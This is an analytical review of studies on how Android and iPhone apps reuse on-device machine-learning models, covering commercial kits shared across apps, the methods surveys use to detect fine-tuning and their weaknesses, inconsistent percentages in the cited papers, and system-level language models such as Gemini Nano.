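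iPhone apps show signs of shared kits too. Hu and colleagues list a text recognition model called SSDOcr in a package tracker, a staff scheduling app and an app that sells tickets. Another model, FindFour, appears in apps from Adidas and the perfume subscription service Scentbird. Two files with the same name aren't necessarily identical, but such unusual names in unrelated apps suggest a common supplier.

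### Shared models for identity checks

Many apps also contain identical commercial models, such as those in the kits that SenseTime and its competitor Face++ sell. Developers license these kits without getting access to their inner workings, and the suppliers often encrypt the models.

Sun and colleagues hashed these encrypted files and looked for identical ones in unrelated apps. The share of encrypted models that were unique, meaning that they appeared in only one app, was 75% on Google Play, 50% on Tencent My App and 19% on 360 Mobile Assistant. The overall figure of 22% therefore mainly reflects the Chinese stores. Hashing may also miss some sharing, because a supplier that used a different key for each customer would produce files with different hashes.

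SenseTime's models were the most widely shared, with 82% of the encrypted ones appearing in more than one app. One file, SenseID_Motion_Liveness.model, which distinguishes a live face from a photograph, was in 81 apps. A weakness in this file could affect identity checks in all of them, even though their developers used no public base model.

Sharing also makes encryption less effective, because an attacker who wants the model can choose the easiest of the 81 apps to break into. Sun and colleagues copied 18 different models from the memory of running apps. These models affected 347 apps, about two fifths of the apps with protected models, so each must have been in at least 19 apps on average.

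The team found 60 cases in which different companies used the same model licence, including one shared by 12 companies. They think some of this use was probably illegal.

Apps outside the Chinese stores also rely on suppliers for identity checks. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues describe a finance app with more than 100,000 installations that lets users log in with their faces. The login uses a kit from Daon, an identity verification company, and the kit checks a licence file before loading its models. This example doesn't show how many other apps contain the same models, so the evidence for concentration comes mainly from China.

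### The same app on Android and iPhone

A model can also appear twice because a developer uses it in both the Android and iPhone versions of an app. Hu and colleagues compared 334 iPhone apps with their Android versions and found that 332 of the 1,883 iPhone models (18%) also occurred in the matching Android app.

In 270 of these cases, both versions used the same file format. The other 62 models were in TensorFlow Lite format on Android and Core ML format on the iPhone, so their hashes would not have matched. The researchers could not easily read the Core ML weights, so they tried converting the Android model to Core ML and comparing the results. If the conversion failed, they checked that the two models had the same structure, ran both on the same inputs, and accepted them as identical only if every output matched.

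Few developers used the same models throughout:

| Android version compared with the iPhone version | App pairs |
|---|---|
| All models the same | 22 (7%) |
| Some models the same | 21 (6%) |
| Completely different models | 125 (37%) |
| No models on Android | 68 (20%) |

The four groups add up to 236 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why the other 98 are missing. If none of those 98 pairs shared a model, all 332 matches came from only 43 apps, almost eight per app. A few apps with many models would then account for much of the reuse.

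The researchers also examined 62 pairs by hand, in which the iPhone versions contained 226 models. They found 45 of these in the Android versions too. These tended to be models the developer had customised for an important function of the app, such as TikTok's networks for detecting faces and estimating age. In 58 cases the Android version did the same job with a different on-device model. The language exchange app Hello Pal, for instance, used SenseTime's face detection on the iPhone and Google's on Android.

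Reuse across platforms therefore often involves a developer's own model, whereas unrelated apps that share a model usually share a supplier's. A flaw in TikTok's age estimation would affect TikTok on both kinds of phone, but not necessarily any other app. A model can also be reused in both ways. Sticker Maker Studio has the same model on both platforms, and the file name, deeplabv3_mnv2_pascal_trainval, is that of a public model for separating objects from their background, which other developers may well have used too. Adding the 332 matches to the counts of copies in unrelated apps could therefore count some models twice.

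### How suppliers can correct a shared model

An attacker who has a model from one app also has the model in every other app that uses the same file. An adversarial example that fools the model in one of these apps will fool it in the others, provided the model receives the same input. The input may differ because apps process pictures before passing them to the model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues give resizing and normalisation (adjusting the range of the pixel values) as examples in their 2026 survey. But if a kit also handles these steps, apps that use it will process their pictures in the same way.

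The supplier, on the other hand, can correct the model for everyone. How quickly a correction reaches users depends on where the phone stores the model. Google describes three arrangements in its documentation for ML Kit:

- A *bundled* model is part of the app. It works as soon as the user has installed the app, even without a connection.
- An *unbundled* model is in Google Play services, system software that Google maintains on most Android phones. The app is smaller, but the feature doesn't work until the phone has downloaded the model.
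- An app can also download a model into its own storage. Google uses this method for features with many variants, such as handwriting recognition, which supports more than 300 languages.

Developers can choose between bundled and unbundled models for face detection, barcode scanning and text recognition, the three tasks that Mobile Vision covered. The unbundled version saves space because several apps can share one copy. The face model was 20 MB when Google added it to Play services (Android Developers Blog, 2020). The phone keeps the model until the user removes every app that needs it.

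If Google finds a fault in an unbundled model, it can replace the model in Play services, and the apps on the phone get the new version automatically, though a faulty update would spread just as easily. With a bundled model, the developer must switch to a newer version of the kit, rebuild the app and publish it, and users must then install the update. If the developer has stopped maintaining the app, it will keep the old model indefinitely.

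Google rarely updates the bundled versions. According to its list of ML Kit releases, the latest Android libraries for face detection, barcode scanning and text recognition date from 7 August 2024. The releases from October 2025 to April 2026 changed only the generative AI features. A developer who rebuilt an app in April 2026 would still have received face, barcode and text models from August 2024 or earlier. A new library also doesn't always contain a new model. Google updated all its iPhone libraries in June 2025, but the only specific change it listed was the removal of a reference to a web domain.

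Unbundled models also make surveys less complete, because they don't appear in the app package. If a hundred apps use Google's barcode model through Play services, a survey finds no copies, although it could find a hundred if each app bundled the model. The counts of identical files therefore understate how many apps rely on Google's models, and could fall even while that number grows.

Hu and colleagues mistakenly treat the Play services version of ML Kit's text recognition as a sign that an app sends its data to the cloud. According to Google's documentation, the model is on the phone. They concluded that for 34 of the 226 iPhone models in their sample, the Android version of the app used a cloud service instead. Some of those supposed cloud services may have been on-device models shared with other apps.

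Google also has a newer service for delivering developers' own models. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* tells developers that only their own apps should use models delivered this way, so the service can help a developer update a model without creating a copy that unrelated apps share.

It is less clear how quickly suppliers of commercial kits can correct their models. Sun and colleagues could not tell whether the kits from SenseTime and Face++ download new models after installation. If they don't, correcting the liveness model would require a new release of each of the 81 apps. Companies that use someone else's licence may not hear about the problem, because the supplier doesn't know them as customers. The seven pairs of identical models that Huang, Hu and Chen found outside Mobile Vision could be even harder to correct, since their developers may not share a supplier.

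## How surveys decide that a model was fine-tuned from a public one

Replacing a model's classifier is enough to change the file's hash, so a hash of the whole file can't identify fine-tuned models. Researchers instead compare models layer by layer. The two Android studies that counted fine-tuned models (Huang, Hu and Chen; Huang and Chen) classify a model as fine-tuned if its layers are at least 80% similar in structure to those of a public model, regardless of its weights.

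### Turning a model into a sequence of layers

Both studies convert each model into a list with one entry per layer. An entry gives the layer's name, the shape of the array it produces and the type of number in the array. For example, Huang, Hu and Chen show this entry for the first convolution of a MobileNet:

MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6, [1,112,112,32], uint8

The layer takes one picture at a time and produces 32 channels of 112 by 112 values, each an 8-bit whole number. The entry doesn't include the weights.

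Two entries match only if all three parts are the same. Huang and Chen illustrate the method with the corresponding layer from another MobileNet. That layer has the same name and does the same job, but it doesn't match because it has 16 channels instead of 32 and uses 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers.

Layer names make the comparison unreliable because they don't affect what a network computes. If a developer's software renames every layer, none of the layers will match the base model's. But two developers who build a network with the same public code will usually get the same layer names, even if each trains it from scratch.

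### Structural similarity

Huang, Hu and Chen look for the longest common subsequence of the two lists, which is the longest series of entries that appears in both in the same order. Other entries may come in between. If it has *L* entries, and the models have *n*₁ and *n*₂ layers, their structural similarity is

2*L* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Suppose a developer takes a base model with 66 layers, removes the last one and adds two new ones. The new model has 67 layers, 65 of which match the base model, so the score is (2 × 65)/(66 + 67), or 0.977. Two models of 66 layers each reach the 80% threshold if at least 53 layers match.

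Huang and Chen changed the formula. They use the Levenshtein distance, the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into the other by inserting, deleting and substituting entries. If this distance is *d*, the similarity is

(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *d*) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

They explain the choice by saying that developers often add layers, which makes the sequences different lengths. The earlier formula can handle this too, as the example shows.

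The result depends on how much a substitution adds to the edit distance, which the paper doesn't give. The standard value is 1. Two models of *n* layers with no layers in common are then *n* substitutions apart, so their similarity is 50%. Two models of equal length could pass the 80% threshold even if 40% of their layers differed.

If a substitution counts as 2 edits, the same as a deletion followed by an insertion, the distance is *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2*L*. Putting this into the new formula gives the old one. Unrelated models score 0, and at most 20% of the layers can differ.

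A substitution cost of 2 seems more likely, because dividing by the combined length is the convention for that cost. *Levenshtein module*, part of the documentation for the Python library RapidFuzz, defines a function called "ratio" that divides by the combined length and counts only insertions and deletions. RapidFuzz describes this way of counting as equivalent to a Levenshtein distance in which substitutions cost 2. A programmer who used this function would get the old formula without choosing a cost. The results also don't suggest a looser measure. After setting aside Google's Mobile Vision files, Huang and Chen classed about a quarter of the models as fine-tuned, compared with half in the earlier study, although the samples differed.

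The cost hardly affects the score when a developer changes only the end of the network. In the example with 66 and 67 layers, a cost of 1 raises the score from 0.977 to 0.985. The cost matters for models that differ from the public one in many places, and the origin of those models is also the most doubtful.

### Where the 80% threshold comes from

Huang, Hu and Chen say only that they set the threshold by experiment. In a pilot study, Huang and Chen compared fine-tuned models from real Android apps with their base models and concluded that 80% was a suitable baseline. Hu and colleagues took the same figure from earlier work when they used public models to identify what the models in iPhone apps were for.

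The pilot study is weak support for the 80% threshold because it compared fine-tuned models only with their own base models. It can show how often a fine-tuned model scores below 80%, but not how often an unrelated model scores above it. The description also omits the number of apps and how the researchers knew which base each model came from.

Huang, Hu and Chen examined the closest matches by hand. This check could have removed false matches, but all 43 models above the threshold appear in their table of fine-tuned models.

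The threshold also excludes some models that were fine-tuned from public ones, which lowers the count. If a developer keeps 65 of the 66 layers and adds 32 or more new ones, the score falls below 80%. Object detectors built on MobileNet can be much longer than the plain classifier, so researchers may recognise them only if the repository contains a similar detector. The score also falls if a developer shortens the base. A model with the first 33 layers of the base and two new ones scores 65%, even if the 33 layers have exactly the weights Google published.

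### Parametric similarity

For pairs that pass the structural threshold, the Android studies then compare the weights. They pair the layers by position and subtract one layer's weights from the other's. If the result is zero, the layers are identical. The parametric similarity is

(longest unbroken run of identical layers) / (number of layers compared)

Huang and Chen adapted a MobileNetV2 by training only a new classifier. This left the weights of 154 of the 156 layers unchanged, for a score of 98.72%. If they had also retrained the last 50 of those 154 layers, the run of unchanged layers would have ended after 104, and the score would have been 67%.

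The length of the run therefore indicates how many layers the developer froze. Huang and Chen use it to distinguish feature extraction from fine-tuning in the strict sense. Neither Android study requires a minimum parametric score to count a model as fine-tuned.

The score counts layers rather than weights, so it can overstate how much of the base model remains. The backbone of MobileNetV2 passes 1,280 numbers to a classifier with 1,000 categories, so the classifier has about 1.28 million of the network's 3.4 million weights. A developer who replaces the classifier discards more than a third of the weights but only one or two of the 156 layers.

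Pairing layers by position also causes errors. If a developer inserts a layer at the front, for instance to adjust the brightness of the picture, every later layer moves one place and the subtraction compares the wrong pairs. Hu and colleagues avoid this by counting identical layers anywhere within the longest common subsequence. If there are *M* of them, the score is

2*M* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The next table applies the formulas to a base model with 66 layers and 32-bit weights. It assumes that every layer has weights and that the last layer is the classifier.

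| How the app's model was made | Structural similarity | Parametric similarity, longest run | Parametric similarity, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier only | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| New classifier, last 20 backbone layers retrained | 0.985 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| New classifier, one layer retrained in the middle | 0.985 | 0.485 | 0.970 |
| New classifier, extra layer at the front | 0.977 | 0 | 0.977 |
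| New classifier, every layer retrained | 0.985 | 0 | 0 |
| Same design trained from scratch for new categories | 0.985 | 0 | 0 |
| New classifier, all layers converted to 8-bit numbers | 0 | Not calculated | 0 |

The variant is better at recognising partial reuse, but Hu and colleagues used it mainly to match iPhone models with Android ones. They accepted a pair only if both scores were 1, so this advantage did not affect the number of matches.

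### Checksums for single layers

Almeida and colleagues searched for identical layers as well as identical files. They calculated a checksum for each layer of each model and compared it with those of other models. Like the parametric scores, this method finds only layers with exactly the same weights. After removing duplicate models, they found that 4.2% of the remaining models differed from another model in at most three layers, which suggests that a developer had retrained only a small part of the network.

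This method compares app models with each other instead of with models in a public repository, so it can detect that two apps share a base model the researchers don't know. But it gives no direct evidence that the base is public. A company that adapts its own private network for two apps produces the same pattern as two unrelated developers who both start from MobileNet. Counting such cases as models derived from public ones makes the total too high.

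Other cases lower the share of related models. If only one app in the crawl uses the weights of a particular public model, the researchers have nothing to match the app with and don't count it. Adding a second app with the same base model would add both to the count. The share therefore depends partly on how many apps the researchers download.

Almeida and colleagues also looked for apps that keep training their models on the phone and found none. The weights in an app package are therefore normally the ones the app uses, so researchers can compare packages without missing later training.

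### Full retraining and training from scratch

A fully retrained public model has the same three scores in the table above as a model trained from scratch on the same design, so no threshold can separate them. The Android studies count both as fine-tuned, so their totals are too high. Using layer checksums gives too low a count of related models, because the checksums link neither kind to the public base and so miss the retrained models.

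The size of the differences in the weights might distinguish fine-tuned models from models trained from scratch. After a short period of fine-tuning, many weights are still close to their public values, whereas training from random starting values usually leads to quite different ones. The studies already calculate these differences, but they record only whether each one is zero.

The papers don't show how many models developers trained from scratch. Small teams rarely have the means to do this, but large companies do, so surveys are likely to mislabel a larger share of the models in large companies' apps as fine-tuned, especially if those companies use Google's published code and keep its layer names.

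### Quantization and format conversion

Quantization makes a model file smaller by replacing the model's 32-bit floating-point numbers with less precise ones, usually 8-bit whole numbers. Because each entry includes the type of number, a quantized model may not match the 32-bit version of the same network at all. If the repository has only the 32-bit version, the model doesn't count as fine-tuned, so the total number of fine-tuned models is too low.

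Two quantized models can have matching structures, but different quantization settings can turn the same original weight into different whole numbers, so subtracting one from the other no longer gives zero. The model still counts as fine-tuned, but its parametric score is too low. Layer checksums have the same problem because they depend on the stored bytes.

Converting a model to another framework can also hide its origin. Hu and colleagues could match Core ML models with TensorFlow Lite originals because they already had the Android version of each app. A survey that starts with an unknown Core ML file has no such original to compare it with. The two Android studies cover only TensorFlow Lite, so their counts leave out any public model that a developer converted to Caffe or ncnn.

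### A public model that looks only half public

One file in the study by Huang, Hu and Chen shows how hard the scores can be to interpret. The file, mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant.tflite, comes from an app called Image Checker, and its name follows the pattern Google used for its downloads. For example, a copy of Android's source code at cnb.cool lists mobilenet_v2_1.0_224_quant.tflite as an 8-bit MobileNetV2 from TensorFlow's website. Huang, Hu and Chen report that the app's model sorts pictures into the ImageNet categories, as the original MobileNet does. The developer apparently downloaded the file and used it unchanged.

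This file's similarity to its supposed base is only 48.03%, while an exact copy should score 100%. The paper doesn't label the score as structural or parametric, but it is probably parametric, because the file is one of ten that the researchers chose from the 43 with structural scores above 80%.

A single changed layer could produce this result. As the table of worked examples shows, one difference in the middle of the network cuts the longest run to just under half. The exact figure is harder to explain, because Huang, Hu and Chen count 66 layers in MobileNet V1, and a run of 31 would give 46.97% while a run of 32 would give 48.48%. They must have counted the layers differently for this comparison or used a slightly different formula.

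Four of the other nine models score between 44.97% and 47.02%. The one that scores 47.02% has a name beginning "mobilenet.letgo.v1" and identifies products, so its developer must have trained at least a new classifier. Its score is still almost the same as that of the file that seems to be unmodified.

The developers may have started from a different release of MobileNet than the one in the researchers' repository, with the same structure but partly different weights. This is more plausible than several developers happening to freeze nearly the same share of the network. If they did start from a different release, these scores understate how much of the public model they kept.

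The file also shows how unmodified models can raise the count. Huang, Hu and Chen removed the Mobile Vision files before they looked for fine-tuned models, but they kept other public models that developers had put into apps unchanged. These copies easily pass the 80% threshold, so the study counts them as fine-tuned.

### A repository of 91 models

Huang, Hu and Chen compared each app model with 91 pretrained models from TensorFlow Hub, including common image networks such as MobileNet, Inception and SqueezeNet, and recorded the closest match. Developers could choose from many more pretrained models, on TensorFlow Hub and elsewhere. If a developer fine-tuned one whose design was not among the 91, the app model appears to have no public base, which lowers the count of fine-tuned models.

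The effect is smaller for popular designs. If a developer fine-tunes a copy of MobileNet from another website, the result still matches Google's version as long as the layer names and number types are the same. The researchers can then identify the original design without having seen the copy.

Unusual or specialised models are easier to miss. Huang, Hu and Chen found no close matches for models that process text or speech. Developers may have trained more of these themselves, but the result would be the same if they had used public text and speech models that weren't among the 91.

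## How many app models are fine-tuned from public ones

The two studies that compared Android models with TensorFlow Hub found 43 and 56 fine-tuned models. These make up 4% to 51% of the models collected, depending on the study and on whether the total includes Google's unmodified files. A third study looked for identical weights instead of similar structure, and found that 9% of distinct models shared a substantial part of their weights with another model. All three studies used apps collected no later than 2022.

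### The 2021 count

Huang, Hu and Chen had 85 of their 267 models left after excluding the Google Mobile Vision files. Of these, 43 (50.59%) were at least 80% similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub.

With Google's files included, the same 43 models are only 16% of all 267. The higher percentage, which leaves those files out, is a better guide to how often developers fine-tune public models when they use something other than Google's ready-made ones. The 16% is the chance that a model file picked at random from these apps was fine-tuned.

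### Where the figure of 61% comes from

The introduction and conclusion of the same paper instead report that 61.18% of the 85 models, which would be 52, are more than 80% similar to one on TensorFlow Hub. But the section that describes the comparison and the table that lists the models by public base both give 43.

The number 52 comes from another part of the study, in which the team compared the app models with each other. Of the 267 models, 234 were similar in structure to at least one other, and subtracting the 182 Mobile Vision files leaves 52. The most likely explanation is that the introduction and conclusion give the result of the wrong comparison.

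The introduction also gives 50.59% as the percentage of models that share more than 43.93% of their parameters with a public model. This can't be right either. The team compared weights only for the 43 models that had passed the structural test, so all 43 would have to score above 43.93% for that to be true. One of them, which identifies spoiled fruit, scores 29.79%. The figure to use is therefore the count of 43 structurally similar models.

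If 52 models resemble another app model and only 43 resemble a public one, at least nine resemble another app model but none of the public models in the comparison. These models may come from a public model on another website, or from a supplier that serves several apps.

### The 2022 count and its denominators

After removing the Mobile Vision files, Huang and Chen had 225 of their 1,345 models left, in 114 apps. They classed 56 of these models, in 53 apps, as fine-tuned.

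The paper expresses the result as 46.49% of apps, which is 53 out of 114. Other denominators give very different percentages:

| Share that is fine-tuned, or contains a fine-tuned model | Huang, Hu and Chen | Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Models other than Google's files | 43 of 85 (51%) | 56 of 225 (25%) |
| All TensorFlow Lite models | 43 of 267 (16%) | 56 of 1,345 (4.2%) |
| Apps with a model other than Google's files | Not given | 53 of 114 (46.5%) |
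| All apps with a TensorFlow Lite model | At most 43 of 101 (43%) | 53 of 394 (13.5%) |
| All apps collected | At most 43 of 62,822 (0.07%) | 53 of 63,112 (0.08%) |

The 46.5% of apps and the 25% of models are based on the same 56 fine-tuned models. The share of apps is higher because the 114 apps have about two non-Google models each, and an app counts if at least one of them is fine-tuned.

The 25% figure is the most useful for understanding how developers obtain their models, because it covers models that someone had to choose or make and doesn't depend on how many models each app has. The 13.5% figure is more relevant to how many apps could inherit a weakness from a public model on TensorFlow Hub, since one weak model is enough to expose an app's users. Among apps in general, fewer than one in a thousand contains a fine-tuned model that these methods can find (last row).

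None of these percentages is weighted by how many people use each app, so a fine-tuned model in a shopping app with millions of users counts the same as one in an app that hardly anyone has installed.

The percentages from the two studies are also hard to reconcile. The number of models other than Google's rose from 85 to 225, but the number of fine-tuned ones rose only from 43 to 56, so their share fell from 51% to 25%. Two random samples of the same kind of app would be unlikely to differ this much by chance. Huang and Chen don't identify the other 169 models. Some may be developers' own designs, and others may come from commercial suppliers or from public models that weren't on TensorFlow Hub.

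### Which public models developers used

Both studies list the public models that the fine-tuned ones most resemble:

| Public base model | Task | Huang, Hu and Chen | Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 and V2 | Image classification | 21 | 24 |
| Inception V3 | Image classification | 2 | 2 |
| SqueezeNet | Image classification | 1 | 1 |
| SSD MobileNet V1 | Object detection | 9 | 9 |
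| Google Mobile Object Localizer | Object detection | 2 | 2 |
| DeepLabv3 | Image segmentation | 7 | 17 |
| PoseNet | Pose estimation | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 43 | 56 |

Inception V3 is a larger image classifier from Google, and SqueezeNet is another small one. SSD MobileNet uses MobileNet as its backbone and adds layers that locate objects. The version in the table was trained on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects. DeepLabv3 assigns every pixel to a category, so an app can use it to, for example, cut a person out of the background. PoseNet estimates the positions of a person's joints.

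MobileNet classifiers account for 49% of the fine-tuned models in the first study and 43% in the second. Including SSD detectors, which also use a MobileNet backbone, raises the shares to 70% and 59%. The true shares may be higher, because DeepLabv3 can also use MobileNet as its backbone. Almeida and colleagues also found MobileNet to be the most popular architecture in their sample of top apps, which used it for segmentation and pose estimation as well as classification.

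The table may also include public models that developers used unchanged. To make a skin cancer classifier from MobileNet, developers must have retrained at least the last layer, because the original model has no skin cancer categories. But an app that finds people and cars in a picture could use the public SSD detector as is. The counts for detection and segmentation are therefore weaker evidence of fine-tuning than those for classification.

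#### Text and speech

Neither list includes a public text or speech model, but the studies provide little evidence about such models because both teams collected apps from image-related categories. At most 12 of the 85 models in the first study were recurrent networks, which developers often used for text and sound at the time.

Other samples also contain few such models. Among the 1,531 models that Almeida and colleagues could classify by purpose, 17 handled text, mostly to complete what a user is typing, and 15 handled sound. In the iPhone sample that Hu and colleagues examined, 20 of the 23 text models identified the language of a text. Hu and colleagues report that one file, tflite_langid.tflite, occurs frequently in such apps, including a translator, an app for checking product ingredients and one for making friends. These developers seem to have used the same finished model rather than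 fine-tuned a public one.

#### Possible overlap between the two studies

The two columns of the table are very similar. Five of the seven rows are identical, and DeepLabv3 accounts for ten of the 13 additional models. The later study covers only 290 more apps than the earlier one, yet it found 293 more apps with models.

One explanation is that Huang and Chen kept much of the earlier collection and added apps they already expected to contain models. But they don't mention any overlap, and their example categories (medicine, vehicles and finance) differ from the earlier paper's (photography, social and shopping), so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

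If the second collection includes the first, only 13 (9%) of the 140 additional models from sources other than Mobile Vision are fine-tuned. The 2022 result would then extend the 2021 count rather than provide a second estimate of the same quantity.

### How many keep the public weights

The counts based on structure include models that may have inherited little or nothing from the public model's training. Huang, Hu and Chen found that only 6 of their 43 models (14% of the 43 and 7% of the 85) shared more than 95% of their layers' weights with the public version. These six are the clearest cases of feature extraction.

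The other 37 are more varied. Of the ten models with published scores, two exceed 95%, one that recognises scenes reaches 81%, and one that recognises plants reaches 75%. The other six are below 50%.

Huang, Hu and Chen also state that app models always have some layers with the same parameters as the public model. This would rule out training from scratch, since two networks trained separately would not end up with identical parameters. However, some layers, such as those that only average their inputs, have no parameters. If they counted these layers as identical, even a model trained from scratch would have a few matching layers. They don't explain how they handled these layers.

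Huang and Chen don't report how many of their 56 models fall into each group, but they describe three apps in detail:

- In an app that recognises traffic signs, the developer kept all of MobileNet V1's backbone and trained only a new classifier.
- In an app that reads banknotes aloud for people with impaired vision, the developer also retrained the last 28 layers of the backbone.
- In a skin cancer app, no part of the backbone was frozen.

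The skin cancer model is in the count only because of its structure, so its developer may have trained it from scratch. There is no way to know how many of the 56 models are like this one.

The researchers also examined two apps that use PyTorch Mobile, a framework outside the main count. One describes obstacles to people with impaired vision, and its developer trained only a new classifier for MobileNet V2. The other diagnoses crop diseases, and its developer retrained the last 20 backbone layers of Inception V3. So developers who use other frameworks also fine-tune public models, but two examples are too few to show how often.

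### Why a comparison of weights gives 9%

In the layer comparison by Almeida and colleagues, 9.02% of distinct models had at least a fifth of their weights in common with another model, and 4.2% differed from another model in no more than three layers. Of the 318 unique models in the April 2021 crawl, this would be about 29 and 13. (No whole number out of 318 gives exactly either percentage, so the team must have used a slightly different total.)

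These figures are much lower than 51% or 25%, but they cover only models with identical layers. Most of the gap disappears when the other studies apply a similar test. In a MobileNet with 66 layers, changing three leaves just over 95% of them unchanged. The 4.2% is therefore best compared with the 7% of models that passed the 95% threshold in the study by Huang, Hu and Chen. The two percentages are close, given that they rest on only 13 and 6 models.

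The looser threshold of a fifth of the weights is harder to compare, because the other studies count layers. Based on the layer sizes that Howard and colleagues published, the first half of the original MobileNet's layers contain only about 6% of its weights. An app model that kept only those layers unchanged would match the public model in about 50% of its layers but in far less than a fifth of its weights. If Almeida and colleagues counted individual weights, their test could have missed several of the partly retrained models that the other method detects.

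They also compared app models only with each other, which lowers the result for public models that are rare in popular apps.

The choice of apps probably also matters. More than half of the fine-tuned models in the 2021 study are image classifiers. These were very rare in the crawl of popular apps, so it contained fewer models that developers were likely to have fine-tuned.

Almeida and colleagues conclude that developers commonly take a widely available pretrained model and train only its last layers. Their figures support this only weakly, since the closest match to that description is the 4.2% of models that differ in up to three layers.

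### No estimate for iPhone apps

Hu and colleagues could have produced a similar figure for the iPhone, because they compared 420 models with TensorFlow Hub to find out what the models were for. They report only those purposes, not how many models had a match.

The closest thing to an estimate is a test of ten image models that appear in both the iPhone and Android versions of an app. Eight were similar enough to a public model on TensorFlow Hub to count as a match. They included models that recognise plants, birds and documents, from apps such as Seek by iNaturalist and HP Smart. The other two, which classify people's gender and detect nudity, had no match.

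The result of eight out of ten can't be generalized to all iPhone apps, because the team chose only models that had a clear and important function in their apps and also existed in a readable Android version. Most models in iPhone apps have no such version. A proper count would also have to deal with Core ML's hard-to-read weights.

### How later papers describe the result

Later accounts state the 2021 study's result more broadly than its data support, as the paper itself did first. Huang, Hu and Chen write in their discussion that "most models currently used in Android apps are fine-tuned" from a few popular ones. Their data show this for 43 of 85 models, after they had excluded two thirds of the models they found. Of all the models in the study, 16% were fine-tuned.

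Hu and colleagues, who include all three of the 2021 paper's authors, later cited that paper for the claim that "over 60% of existing DL models in industrial apps" have a structure comparable to that of a model on TensorFlow Hub. The claim repeats the doubtful 61.18% and omits that this percentage covers only models other than Google's. Even if the count of 52 models were correct, they would be 19% of all the models in the 2021 study.

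Other papers cite the finding without a number. Huang and Chen write that mobile apps "usually" rely on pretrained models and transfer learning, and cite the 2021 paper as one of two sources. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) say pretrained models from TensorFlow Hub are "commonly employed" in apps, citing the papers from 2021 and 2022. These citations all lead back to the same two counts, by largely the same researchers, so they are not independent evidence for the claim.

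Developers commonly use pretrained models if this includes Google's unmodified files, which made up most of the models in both crawls. The evidence doesn't show that developers commonly fine-tune pretrained models.

### Crawls since 2022

No one appears to have published a comparable count since 2022, although researchers still collect models from apps. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) describes a search of 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022. The researchers found TensorFlow packages in 674 of them and extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models. They wanted the models to test whether existing tools could convert them into a trainable format, which doesn't require knowing where a model came from.

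Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 apps from Google Play and the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant, and extracted 89 models from 66 of them. They studied backdoors, hidden changes that make a model give a wrong answer when it receives a particular signal. Forty of the 89 models were image classifiers, a far larger share than in the sample of top apps.

The researchers describe the purpose of 11 models they understood well. Two recognise objects in general, but the other nine have narrow tasks such as identifying retinal diseases, banknotes or plant seedlings. A general-purpose classifier would not have the right categories for these tasks, so someone must have trained at least the final layer. This makes fine-tuning plausible, but identifying the base model, if there was one, would require a comparison with public models.

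*THEMIS*, a more recent paper by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, is about protecting on-device models from theft. Its first author also led both Android counts and is the researcher best placed to repeat them, but has since moved on to this other problem.

Researchers could make a new count without a new crawl by using existing methods to compare the 244 models from the 2024 study with public models. Those 244 come from apps released in 2021 and 2022. Researchers would also have far more public models to compare them with than the 91 that Huang, Hu and Chen used. The larger set could reveal public bases that the earlier studies missed, so a higher share of fine-tuned models would not by itself mean that developers had begun to fine-tune more often.

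## Models supplied by the phone's operating system, and small language models

Even a new crawl of app packages would miss models that apps share through the operating system. Many recent phones have a language model in the operating system, and apps send it requests instead of including their own. These apps all use the same weights, but their packages contain no model file. Google already shared its small face and barcode models this way through Play services. There is more reason to share language models, because a separate copy for each app could take up a gigabyte or more.

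### Gemini Nano on Android

Gemini Nano is Google's language model for phones. According to Google's document *Gemini Nano*, it runs in AICore, a system service that downloads and updates the model. Developers use it through ML Kit, which also supplies Google's barcode scanner. Apps can use the model to summarise, proofread or rewrite text, describe an image, or respond to a prompt from the developer.

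The app passes its text or image to AICore, which checks it against safety filters, runs the model, and checks the answer before returning it. AICore processes each request separately and keeps no record of it afterwards. The app never handles the model's weights. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* explains that all apps share one copy of the model on the phone. Each app has a quota, and only the app in the foreground can use the model.

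Different phones have different versions of Gemini Nano. In July 2026, Google listed 31 devices with version 2 and 29 with version 3 on which developers could use their own prompts. *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that version 4 followed in August on seven phones, the four in the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables. In April 2026, the Android Developers Blog said that more than 140 million devices had Gemini Nano. That figure doesn't show how many apps use the model.

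Gemini Nano is also related to Google's Gemma models, which are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Version 3 of Gemini Nano has the same architecture as Gemma 3n, according to an October 2025 post on the Android Developers Blog, but not necessarily the same weights. The connection is closer for version 4, because Google calls Gemma 4 the foundation of Gemini Nano 4 and promises that code written for one will work with the other. Google also mentions further performance optimisations but doesn't say how much they change the weights.

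Gemini Nano 4 is therefore derived from a public model, but Google did the adapting. A developer whose app uses it would not belong in a count of developers who fine-tune public models, even though the app depends on a model derived from one.

### Apple's Foundation Models framework

Apple's equivalent is the Foundation Models framework, which gives apps access to the language model behind Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. It requires iOS 26 or later and a recent enough device. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions of the model so far: one for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0.

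Before iOS 27, all supported devices with the same system version had the same model. There are now two models, which Apple says it built in collaboration with Google. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so most of the model can stay in the phone's storage instead of its working memory. The iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max run the larger model, and other supported iPhones run the smaller one.

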